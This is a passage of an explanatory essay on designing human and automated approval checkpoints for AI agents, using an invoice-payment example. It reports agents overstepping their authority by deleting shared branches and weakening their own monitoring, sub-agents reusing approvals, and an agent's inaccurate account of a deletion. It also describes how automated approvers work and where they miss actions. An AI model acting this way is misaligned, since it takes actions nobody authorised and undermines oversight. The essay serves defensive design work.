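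Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't show that slower review catches more defects. In successful attempts they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), probably reading or thinking.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones), though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after people had seen their results. About the same share of people did extra checks in both rounds, but the checks were better aimed in the second.

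An obvious failure also seemed to sharpen attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a task with an obvious defect, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The 9% figure comes from only six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before and after an obvious failure (39% and 40%). If the effect is real, a finance manager who catches a bad payment on Monday may go back to checking less carefully after one good payment on Tuesday.

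These were short exercises with planted defects, and at least one participant said the stakes were too low to deserve much effort. People reviewing their own company's payments might try harder, but they would also have less time and usually no warning that the checks are incomplete.

### Does a better summary help?

If approvers fail because they look in the wrong place, a better account of the agent's work might show them where to look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft Research in three studies of twelve people each. All participants worked for a large technology company and had used agents before. They reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, the browsing agent whose users approve its plan and risky actions.

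The first study used the product unchanged, with its trace, a long list of steps, explanations and screenshots. Participants found the trace wordy and hard to return to, and they missed small errors that changed the answer. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

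The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished work, with the full trace still available. The researchers made the summaries by hand, and participants judged whether each answer was correct.

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main steps in order | 39% (9 of 23) | 427 seconds |
| Citation | A short text with links to screenshots | 52% (12 of 23) | 294 seconds |
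| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 542 seconds |

The flowchart did worst because it showed the process, which usually looked sensible. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. But a reasonable plan can still go wrong at one step, such as reading the price from the wrong row. The specification summary drew attention to the result instead, although some people felt lost without the steps. The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks, and the best and worst designs differed by six judgements.

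For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked both to the relevant lines and screenshots. Twelve new participants each reviewed eight answers, four with this interface and four with a version of the original. Half the answers were wrong.

Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers. Participants took 230 seconds to catch an error with the new interface and 271 with the old, though with so few people the difference could be chance. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface,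 up from 3.6 with the old.

The ticks may be to blame. A requirement got a tick whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if that was false, so a tick could repeat the agent's mistake in a more reassuring form. Participants could also redo the tasks in a browser, which may have hidden a benefit that would appear in hurried everyday use. Still, in the evidence so far, tidier presentation speeds up review and makes people more confident without helping them catch more mistakes.

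### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

How much a piece of evidence should reassure an approver depends on how much more often it appears with right answers than with wrong ones. In terms of odds:

odds of an error after seeing the evidence = odds before × Pr(evidence | wrong) ÷ Pr(evidence | right)

Evidence is diagnostic if it appears much more often, or much less often, with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose that 2% of payments are wrong, and that the agent writes "I checked the amount against the ledger" beside 99% of the right payments and 95% of the wrong ones. Seeing this line lowers the chance that a payment is wrong only from 2% to 1.9%. If nobody entered a credit note in the ledger, an agent that overlooked it would still write the line in good faith.

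Now suppose the company has a statement from Northfield Timber of what it thinks it is owed, and that such statements match 97% of the right payments and 5% of the wrong ones. If the statement matches the payment, the chance of an error drops to about 0.1%. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 39%, which is a good reason to stop. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of evidence doesn't depend on the exact figures.

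Experiments suggest that a good explanation mostly makes people agree, though in principle it could help an approver find the flaw in an argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), crowdworkers on Prolific judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, with different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, people working alone were right 69% of the time.

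People's accuracy rose to 73% when they saw only the search results and word-for-word quotations that the fact-checker had chosen. This evidence helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right (79% against 71%) and did no harm when it was wrong (64% against 62%). Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but made people significantly worse when it was wrong, so there was no reliable gain overall.

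Showing the system's confidence didn't solve the problem either. This fact-checker's confidence was more reliable than most. It came from running the model up to 50 times and counting how often the runs agreed, and it matched actual accuracy fairly well. People who saw it alongside the verdict still followed the system's wrong verdicts. An agent that writes "I am confident" offers much less, since nobody has compared that statement with its error rate. Later, when participants had more practice, even the quotations stopped helping, and participants did worse with verdicts and confidence than with no help at all.

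Specialists also accept wrong answers that look right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. A finance manager who has seen an agent handle ten payments well is in much the same position.

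An explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Even when it does, it usually rests on the same premise as the mistake. For example, if the agent wrongly assumes that an invoice is payable in full, its explanation of the amount will start from that assumption.

### What a request should contain

A permission prompt should show the exact change and its target. For a payment, that means the payee, the full account number, the amount and the invoice, all copied by the harness from the tool call that will run. None of these experiments tested this requirement separately, since participants always saw the finished answer. The case for it is mostly logical, because nobody can judge a payment without knowing where it goes. Reports of agents damaging users' files also include many prompts that gave the user too little information.

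An approver also needs to see the current state of whatever the action would change, and a program should read that state directly from the system. In the first Microsoft study, one participant asked the agent to add a pizza and some side dishes to an online order. The log listed three items added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. For a payment, the current state includes when the bank details last changed, what they were before, and what the company has already paid this supplier from any account.

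The approver needs to see the assumptions the agent made. The aquarium charged residents of Washington State less, and the agent assumed the family lived elsewhere. Only two of the twelve participants noticed. In the second study, participants praised the list of assumptions and sometimes used it to find errors, and the summary that did best included it. But a list of sensible-sounding assumptions can also persuade, and one participant in the third study accepted a result for that reason. An agent also can't list an assumption it hasn't identified.

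Making people engage with assumptions has had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for writing tasks. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would change if a step were different, some did both, and some got no questions. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only against the "what if" group. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely to judge a draft correctly than people who got no questions. Assumptions are worth showing because it takes little effort, but the evidence doesn't justify a compulsory quiz about them.

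The approver must see *what the agent looked for and did not find*. When the agent could not find the aquarium's price for a child, it used an estimate, which then looked like any other number in the sum. One participant in the second study preferred the specification summary because only it showed what the agent had been unable to find. No experiment has measured the effect of this information separately. It is useful only if it includes where the agent looked. "No credit notes found" sounds reassuring, but from "no credit notes in the ledger; inbox not searched" the manager can see that the inbox still needs checking.

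The approver should be able to open the invoice, the email or the bank record itself, without relying on the agent's account of it. The best evidence for this is the gain from plain quotations in the Google DeepMind experiment, although that gain was small and disappeared with practice. A link to the source is not enough, because the approver still has to check the answer against it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) searched 1,406 pages of bank reports for 18 figures. The page each figure came from was among the top three results every time, but they point out that finding the page is different from verifying the number in the table.

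The agent's choice of sources can also mislead the approver. A participant in the second Microsoft study complained, "We can only validate by the path they go through." If the agent opens only the invoice and the ledger, its links to both will be accurate, but the credit note will still be missing. For each kind of action, the harness should therefore attach certain records whether or not the agent consulted them.

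The approver must see *a test that would come out differently if the answer were wrong*. This item has the strongest support. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 silent-defect tasks where they produced evidence that could reveal it, and in two of the other 36. Part of that gap must reflect skill, because people who know what to test are also better at finding errors in other ways. But such a test should help anyone, because, as in the refund example, an approver can't tell that a refund is missing from a plausible total just by looking at the total.

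The person who designs the checkpoint should choose the test by listing the ways the work usually goes wrong and asking what each would change. An agent can run the test, and a program that observes an action's real effects can sometimes supply the result. Letting the agent also choose the test is riskier, because an agent that left refunds out of its work probably won't test one either.

If the agent writes the test, somebody has to check the test too, and people are bad at this. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error unless some statement about the result is true. One assertion in the paper was for a program that reports whether any two numbers in a list are close together. It ignored pairs of equal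 numbers, so it would raise an error when the program correctly answered "yes" for a list of two fives. It also checked nothing when the answer was "no".

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases. If half the assertions in a batch were wrong, 41% of those that passed such a review would be wrong. Plain-language explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made the programmers less accurate and more confident.

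The effort a check takes also matters. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task. Comparing two totals takes a few seconds, but reading the past three months of a supplier's emails takes longer than preparing the payment, so few approvers will do it eleven times.

### Should the approver decide before seeing the agent's answer?

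A permission prompt shows the agent's answer first, and the approver then looks for reasons to disagree. The prompt could instead hide the answer until the approver has formed their own. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to delay an AI's suggestion with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer, others had to click to see the suggestion, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI.

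When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with forcing and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first is better than waiting half a minute.

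Across all the meals, with right and wrong suggestions combined, forcing made no difference (57% against 56%), and people without AI did worse, at 42%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) explains that forcing made no overall difference because it also makes people follow correct advice less often. This trade-off may be acceptable for an approval checkpoint, because refusing a correct payment delays it, while approving a wrong one may lose the money.

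Other evidence also suggests showing the agent's summary last. In *First Impressions* (2026), shoppers read an AI summary of a product and reviews by its users. The summary affected their opinion more when they saw it before the reviews than after, while the reviews had the same influence in either order. If this also holds for approvals, an approver should see the invoice and the supplier's statement before the agent's summary.

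Judging first has several costs besides time:

- People dislike it. Participants in the carbohydrate experiment gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and approvers who dislike a step look for ways to switch it off.
- It helps some people more than others. The gains were larger for participants who enjoy effortful thinking.
- It doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing designs all failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.
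- The approver's own first answer can become an anchor. Huang and colleagues raise this worry about their own proposal, in which an accountant records an estimate before seeing the model's output, then checks the linked sources and writes down a conclusion. They haven't tested whether this improves accountants' judgement.

The workflow in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) has a person settle certain choices in an AI-assisted study before the results are visible, so that nobody can pick the method that gives the preferred answer. The paper has no observations of how people made these decisions, so it doesn't measure what approvers catch.

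The earlier break-even formula gives a rough limit on what judging first may cost. If 2% of payments are wrong and each loses €5,000, raising the catch rate by ten percentage points saves €10 per request. If the finance manager takes five minutes to type in an amount, that saving may not cover the cost of the time. If each wrong payment loses €50,000, the same improvement saves €100. It makes sense to require an independent figure only when the payment exceeds a certain sum or the bank details are new.

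### The invoice request, rewritten

The original prompt showed Northfield Timber, €18,400.00 and the last four digits of an account. The new version below is based on the same facts, including that the agent missed the credit note. The right-hand column is for the designer, and the manager would not see it.

| On the manager's screen | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Pay €18,400.00 to Northfield Timber for invoice 2291. Full account number shown. | The harness copies it from the payment call |
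| This account has been in Northfield's record since March 2023. No change since. | The harness reads the supplier record |
| Paid to Northfield in the last 60 days, from all company accounts: nothing for invoice 2291. | The harness reads the bank records |
| Northfield's statement of account: €16,100.00 owed. This payment: €18,400.00. Difference: €2,300.00, unexplained. | The harness compares the payment with a statement that the bookkeeper requested |
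| Credit notes: none in the ledger. Inbox not searched for credit notes. | The harness lists the searches in its log |
| Assumed that the company kept all the goods on the invoice. | The agent |
| Open: invoice, delivery note, statement. | The harness attaches the originals |
| Pay / Change the amount / Hold and ask / Refuse | |

The fourth row is the most useful for catching the error. The agent doesn't know about the credit note, so even an honest explanation from it would leave the note out, but Northfield has recorded the credit. The manager can see the mismatch in seconds, without reading the inbox or understanding how the agent works. The fifth row then suggests where the missing €2,300 might be.

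The table shows both amounts instead of a green tick or a red cross, because a tick would show only that some comparison succeeded. The screen should highlight unexplained differences, as a participant in the second Microsoft study suggested for requirements that the agent hadn't verified. Without highlighting, eleven requests of this length would bring on the approval fatigue that the details were meant to overcome. For routine payments where everything matches, the screen could show the first four rows and keep the rest one click away.

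If a fraudster had supplied the account number, the second row would read "changed three days ago, previously ending 0926, after an email". A statement from the same fraudster would match the payment, so comparing the two would not catch the error. The bookkeeper can instead phone Northfield on a number that was in the record before the email arrived. Northfield would confirm the new account only if it had really changed its bank.

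For a payment this large, the manager could also work out the amount owed before seeing the agent's figure. The screen would show the invoice, the delivery note and the statement, with an empty box for the amount. The manager needs all three documents, including any the agent overlooked, because from the invoice alone they would also arrive at €18,400, and the match wouldn't show that the figure was right.

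No study has tested a whole request like this on people who approve payments. It also depends on work outside the software, because somebody has to ask suppliers for statements and store them where the agent can't alter them. Many tasks have no second record like the supplier's statement to check against. When an agent drafts a market analysis or restructures a large program, the approver may have to repeat part of the work or accept it on trust.

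## What exactly does a yes authorise?

Even when an approver has good evidence, their approval can be misapplied. The agent may take a yes to cover more than the person meant, or the harness may act on it after the facts have changed. The remedy is to ask for approval of one exact action, store that approval where the agent can't alter it, and check again that the action matches it just before acting.

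### How an agent stretches an instruction

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its coding agent overstepped. In one, a user asked it to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared group of computers and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

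In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Both users had asked for something to be done, and the agents chose the details that made it dangerous.

Anthropic's automated approver can also misjudge what a user has authorised. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, the approver identified the danger, such as a deletion, but treated something in the session as consent when it didn't cover the action. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The sample is small, but Anthropic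 tried rewording the approver's instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

It is hard to judge from a conversation whether a yes covers a particular action. A system can avoid most of these judgements by asking for approval once the details of the action are known. If a user says "Cancel my job", for example, the system can find the job and then ask, "Cancel job 48213, which you started at 09:14?"

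### From proposal to receipt

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture on programming with agents, sets out a mechanism that ties approval to one exact effect and never to a goal. For the furniture company's payment to Northfield Timber, it would work like this:

1. The agent prepares a proposal without carrying it out. The proposal is a fixed record of the payee, full account number, amount, invoice and payment date, along with the facts it depends on, such as that nobody has paid the invoice yet.
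2. The system checks the proposal for missing or ambiguous fields, such as a supplier name that matches two records. It also checks whether this agent may request payments at all, since a complete proposal can still be forbidden.
3. The finance manager sees that proposal, on a screen that the software builds from the stored record.
4. If the manager says yes, the system stores the approval with a digest of the proposal, the manager's verified identity, a limit of one payment, an expiry time and a random number that works only once.
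5. When the payment is due, a separate process computes the digest again from the payment it is about to make, and checks the listed facts against the ledger and the bank. If anything differs, it stops and prepares a new proposal.
6. If everything matches, the process marks the random number as used, makes the payment and files a receipt. The receipt records who approved the payment, what the process checked and the bank's reference number.

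The digest is the same kind of hash that can fingerprint an agent's configuration, so it changes if one digit of the amount does. The process may pay only if all four conditions hold:

digest(payment now) = digest(approved proposal), time < expiry, number unused, listed facts still true.

In the last step, the process marks the number before paying, because if it paid first and crashed before marking the number, a restart would pay Northfield twice. If it crashes after marking the number but before paying, the payment doesn't go out and somebody has to look into it, which is a less serious mistake.

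When a system compares an action with what the user approved, it should ignore differences that don't matter. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser agent that records the payee and amount at approval and compares them with the outgoing request. It ignores differences in spacing and capitalisation, but any real difference cancels the payment and the agent asks for approval again. The study used a simulated approver, so it supports the design but can't show how carefully people would read the request.

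The second check is needed even when the approval looks secure, which is when many systems would leave it out. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) states, "Authorization binding is not equivalent to execution binding." Even a mathematical proof that someone authorised a request is computed beforehand, so it can't account for what happens between the approval and the act.

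The receipt should come from the process and the bank, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as it was after the deletion at Replit.

### Why the check must run outside the model

Whether a model follows a rule in its instructions can depend on the other text it reads, such as an email saying "the finance manager has already approved this". A check in ordinary software, between the model and the payment tool, runs every time, regardless of the model's reasoning. Anthropic draws the same distinction in the manual for Claude Code, where instructions affect what the agent tries to do, while the harness enforces the permission rules.

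The approver's identity needs the same protection. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system in which every message from a user is signed with that user's secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, the content, a random number and the time. A gateway outside the agent's machine rejects any message that is more than five minutes old or that it has seen before, and the agent can call tools only for a limited time after a verified message. An unsigned claim that the owner approved something therefore confers no authority.

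The agent must also have no access to the store of approvals or the bank password. A digest isn't secret, so an agent that could write to the store could approve its own proposals. Only the payment process should have the bank password.

Many companies will have to build approval checkpoints themselves. As UT Austin points out, the permission prompts in a coding agent cover only the calls the agent makes through its harness. If the agent writes a program that pays invoices every night, no prompt appears when the program runs.

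### A test of a checkpoint outside the agent

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built and tested part of this mechanism in *Designing for Doubt*. They put a software wrapper around each sensitive tool. Before a call runs, the wrapper checks that all required fields are present. If the user says "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" and the company has two Sarahs, it blocks the call and lists what is missing, the employee number and the reason for the bonus. Next, a separate model reads the conversation and decides whether the user has explicitly approved the action. After the call, the wrapper checks up to five times for the expected change, such as a new entry in the ledger, and warns if it doesn't find one.

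The study tested seven models in 144 simulated scenarios covering personnel administration and server management. In 120 of these, the agent should have stopped or raised a warning because a detail, an approval or a confirmation of the result was missing. In the other 24, the user had clearly authorised the action. The table shows four of the models. The first figure in each cell is the share of the 120 hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped or warned, and the second is the share of the 24 authorised actions it carried out.

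| Model | No safety instructions | Instructions only | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

The wrapper gave all seven models their best safety scores, between 87.5% and 91%. Results were erratic when the models were only instructed to avoid guessing and to try to make sure the user wanted to proceed with sensitive operations. With these instructions, GPT-4o carried out only one of the 24 authorised actions, down from 19, because it kept asking for a confirmation the user had already given.

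The safety gain is more convincing than the gain in usefulness. The wrapper came with an instruction not to ask again once the user had agreed, which the "instructions only" version lacked. That instruction alone might explain much of GPT-4o's recovery from 4% to 92%. There are also only 24 authorised cases, and these are probably four situations in six wordings each, because the researchers wrote 24 scenarios in total and had a model paraphrase each one five times.

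Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining 9–12.5% of hazardous scenarios to agents that declined on their own before calling a tool, so the wrapper had nothing to block. If that is right, those runs did no harm, but they count as failures in the safety score.

The wrapper also doesn't store the exact proposal. Its second model infers consent from the conversation, the same judgement that Anthropic's automated approver got wrong. The experiment therefore supports enforcing checks outside the agent, but it doesn't test digests or rechecking after a delay.

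### Approved on Monday, due on Wednesday

Suppose the manager has found the missing credit note and on Monday approves a payment of €16,100 to Northfield's account ending 4471, due on Wednesday at ten. On Tuesday an email announces that Northfield has changed banks, and the bookkeeper changes the account in the supplier record to one ending 8350. What happens on Wednesday depends on what the approval covers.

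| What the approval covers | If the email is a fraud | If Northfield really changed banks |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier name and amount | The system looks up the account and pays the fraudster | Northfield gets its money |
| Exact account, with no recheck | Northfield gets its money | The money goes to an account that may be closed |
| Exact account, with a recheck | The payment stops, and the manager sees both accounts | The payment stops, and goes out after a phone call |

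In the first row, nobody breaks a rule. The manager did approve paying Northfield €16,100, and a digest of the name and the amount would still match on Wednesday, because a digest protects only the fields it includes. In the second row, the company avoids the fraud by luck, because the process pays an account that the company's records no longer show.

In the third row, the process finds that the account in the supplier record has changed since Monday. It prepares a new proposal, which shows that the account ended in 4471 when the manager approved the payment and changed to 8350 on Tuesday after an email. The bookkeeper phones Northfield on the old number, and the manager decides again. Monday's yes no longer applies, even if the change is genuine. Checking a genuine change takes a phone call and may delay the payment, while missing a fraud would cost the company €16,100.

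The company has to choose which facts to recheck. If any edit to the supplier record stopped the payment, correcting a typo in Northfield's address would send the manager another approval request. The account, the amount owed and whether anyone has already paid clearly need rechecking. So does the supplier's phone number, because the bookkeeper relies on it to confirm a change of bank, and a fraudster might change it first. After the recheck, the process should use the account number from the approved proposal instead of looking it up again, since the record could change in the seconds before payment.

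### Long waits

An approval's expiry time has to fit the task. UT Austin's example uses 15 minutes, which is too short for a payment approved two days ahead. That approval could last until the close of business on Wednesday.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers on its cloud platform, describes approval steps that can stay open for months or years. Its sample code for expense claims checks the claim once, waits up to seven days for an answer, and then processes the claim without checking it again. The sample is only meant to show how to wait, but developers who copy it may also leave out the second check.

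If, for illustration, there is a 0.5% chance each day that one of the relevant facts changes, the chance that something has changed is 1% after two days, 3.4% after a week and 36% after three months. At any steady rate, a longer wait makes the recheck more important.

An approver's silence should never count as a yes. Cloudflare's guide shows a reminder after four hours without an answer and a message to a manager after 24. If the time runs out, Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a safe fallback, which usually means blocking the action.

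### "Don't ask again"

A standing permission covers actions the agent has not yet proposed, so nobody can compute a digest of them. In an example from the Anthropic manual, Claude Code asks to run a project's tests and offers to stop asking for any command that begins the same way. If the user accepts, the rule applies to every future session in that project, whereas permission to edit files ends with the session.

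Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. If the user chooses it for several commands joined together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each one that needed approval. Users can still write much broader rules by hand, but Claude Code drops the broadest ones when a session enters auto mode, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the automated approver.

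AWS points out that with a standing permission, a person exercises judgement when granting it rather than before each action. It therefore advises recording each permission, making it revocable, and limiting it to a specific command, kind of input or resource. AWS says nobody should issue a permission for every action of a given type. High-risk actions should be ineligible for standing permission or need periodic reconfirmation.

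Software also has to be able to test each limit. Instead of excluding "unusual" invoices, the furniture company's permission to pay up to €5,000 could exclude suppliers whose bank details changed recently and amounts that differ from the supplier's statement.

A single yes can also include a second permission that the person approving hardly notices. When Claude Code presents a plan, the first option approves it and switches the session to auto mode, so an automated approver reviews the later steps. Another option approves the plan but still prompts the user for each edit.

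A condition attached to a yes may reach the agent too late to change the action. Claude Code lets users add a comment when they approve an action, but passes the comment to the model only after the action has run. If a payment tool worked this way and the manager approved €18,400 with the comment "but subtract the credit note", the tool would pay the full sum. The manager would need to change the amount in the proposal, which would give the proposal a new digest.

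### Batches

One yes can cover all eleven payments if the proposal lists each one, but its scope becomes unclear if an item changes afterwards. In a UT Austin exercise, a program is ready to publish grades for 120 students, and one score changes after the teacher's approval. The task is to decide what the approval covers and which changes need a new one.

With a single digest for the whole file, the change holds back all 120 grades, while a digest for each student lets the other 119 go out. Separate digests are better if the grades are independent. But if the teacher scaled the scores to the class average, one change may affect every grade, and the whole batch should go back.

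The company's invoices are mostly independent, so each payment should have its own digest and single-use number. If one supplier's bank details change, the other ten payments can still go out, and if the process crashes after six, it can resume with the seventh. If the agent adds a twelfth payment later, it would not go out because it would have no approval. However, if the manager's screen showed only "11 payments" and a total, the digests would cover eleven account numbers that the manager had never seen.

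### Approvals passed to sub-agents

An agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent, another agent that it starts and instructs. Inside the sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has its automated approver check the task at the handover, when it is still clear that the agent chose it. The approver also reviews the sub-agent's actions at the end, but only gives a warning if it finds a problem. It reviews messages between agents before they are delivered.

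Without checks on which agent is using an approval, it can easily spread from one agent to another. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested one coding agent and found that a sub-agent used the main session's approval in 18 of 19 runs. Tying each approval to one agent and session stopped this, but it did not stop the side effects of approved commands.

Exact approvals are fairly safe to pass on to sub-agents. If a sub-agent submits the approved Northfield payment, the payment process makes the same payment it would have made for the main agent, and only once. With a standing permission, the sub-agent chooses the supplier and the amount, perhaps without having seen the manager's instructions. Four sub-agents that each inherited a €5,000 limit could spend €20,000 between them. A standing permission should therefore name the agent that holds it, and any sub-agents allowed to use it should share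 one limit.

### When the approved act is the wrong one

Suppose the manager had overlooked the missing credit note and approved €18,400. The digest matches, the account hasn't changed, and the invoice is still unpaid, so the process pays €18,400 and files an accurate receipt. Binding a yes to an act ensures that the company does what the manager approved, but not that the manager was right to approve it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a perfect binding mechanism would have let those commands run as approved.

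The guarantee is also weaker when the approver agrees to a command instead of its effects. If the manager approves "run the month-end script", a digest of those words still matches after somebody edits the script. Adding a digest of the script's contents detects the edit, but the script may call an outside accounting service that behaves differently the next day. Approving the effects is safer. The company can run the script on a copy of the ledger, and the manager can approve the list of entries it produces. The separate process then posts only those entries.

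## When can a second model approve in place of a person?

A second model can approve actions in place of a person when the harm would show in the evidence it reads and the company could tolerate the harmful actions it misses. Many of a coding agent's actions meet these conditions. The furniture company's payments meet them less well, because the sign that a payment is wrong may be in an email that neither model has read.

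### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, the automated approver in Claude Code, doesn't review everything. Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, and anything a narrow user rule allows | It runs without review |
| Editing files inside the project folder | It runs without review, because version control lets the user see and reverse the change |
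| Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new sub-agents, changes to files elsewhere | The automated approver decides |

The approver model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model gets the same input again and reasons before it decides. Reasoning takes more compute, so the approver does it only for flagged actions.

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for both steps. It measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls from its staff's sessions, and false negatives on 52 real cases of agents going too far, which it calls "overeager" actions.

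| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning step cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but it also released some actions that the filter had been right to stop. At these rates, for the developer who answers 2,000 prompts a month, four of them dangerous, the filter alone would cause 170 needless blocks a month, which few developers would tolerate, and miss about three dangerous actions a year. Adding the reasoning step would reduce the needless blocks to eight a month but increase the missed dangerous actions to eight a year.

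Reasoning made the approver better at telling the two kinds of action apart, not just more lenient. Sensitivity, the *d′* of signal detection theory, rises from about 2.9 for the filter to 3.6 for both steps. The 17% is a rough figure. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic tuned the filter on the same cases, which tends to make results look better than they would on new ones.

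The approver reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could persuade the approver by writing that "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes tool results, because hostile text would enter there. In Anthropic's tests, the approver did worse on the overeager actions when it also saw explanations and tool results. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

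This choice means that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 48213, the approver can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the approver a few facts from the harness. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, for example, the approver now sees what work is unsaved.

The approver compares each action with more than twenty default block rules, written in ordinary language. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. By default, anything beyond the current project counts as outside. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the manual for these settings, distinguishes hard rules, which nobody can override by asking, from soft rules, which a listed exception or an explicit request can override.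 A developer's personal exception can override a soft rule set by the whole organisation, so a company needs a hard rule for anything that must never happen.

When the approver blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the person. If there is nobody to ask, the harness ends the run. A needless block therefore usually leads to only one retry, and the user may never notice it.

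All of this is built to catch actions that nobody authorised. Suppose an approver of this kind reviewed the €18,400 payment to Northfield Timber. It would read the manager's instruction, "settle this month's overdue supplier invoices", and a call to the payment tool. If it blocked the payment because the manager never named Northfield, it would block the other ten too. If a rule allowed payments to suppliers in the ledger, it would let all eleven through. It can't single out the wrong payment because nothing it reads mentions the credit note. To catch the error, it would need the same evidence as the manager, such as the supplier's own statement.

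### From an option to the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, version 2.1.283 later made it the built-in starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Users and administrators can still choose another mode.

Anthropic justified the August change partly with its experiment on 1,053 testers and partly with the flagged sessions, in which a model had found serious unrequested harm more often under manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data.

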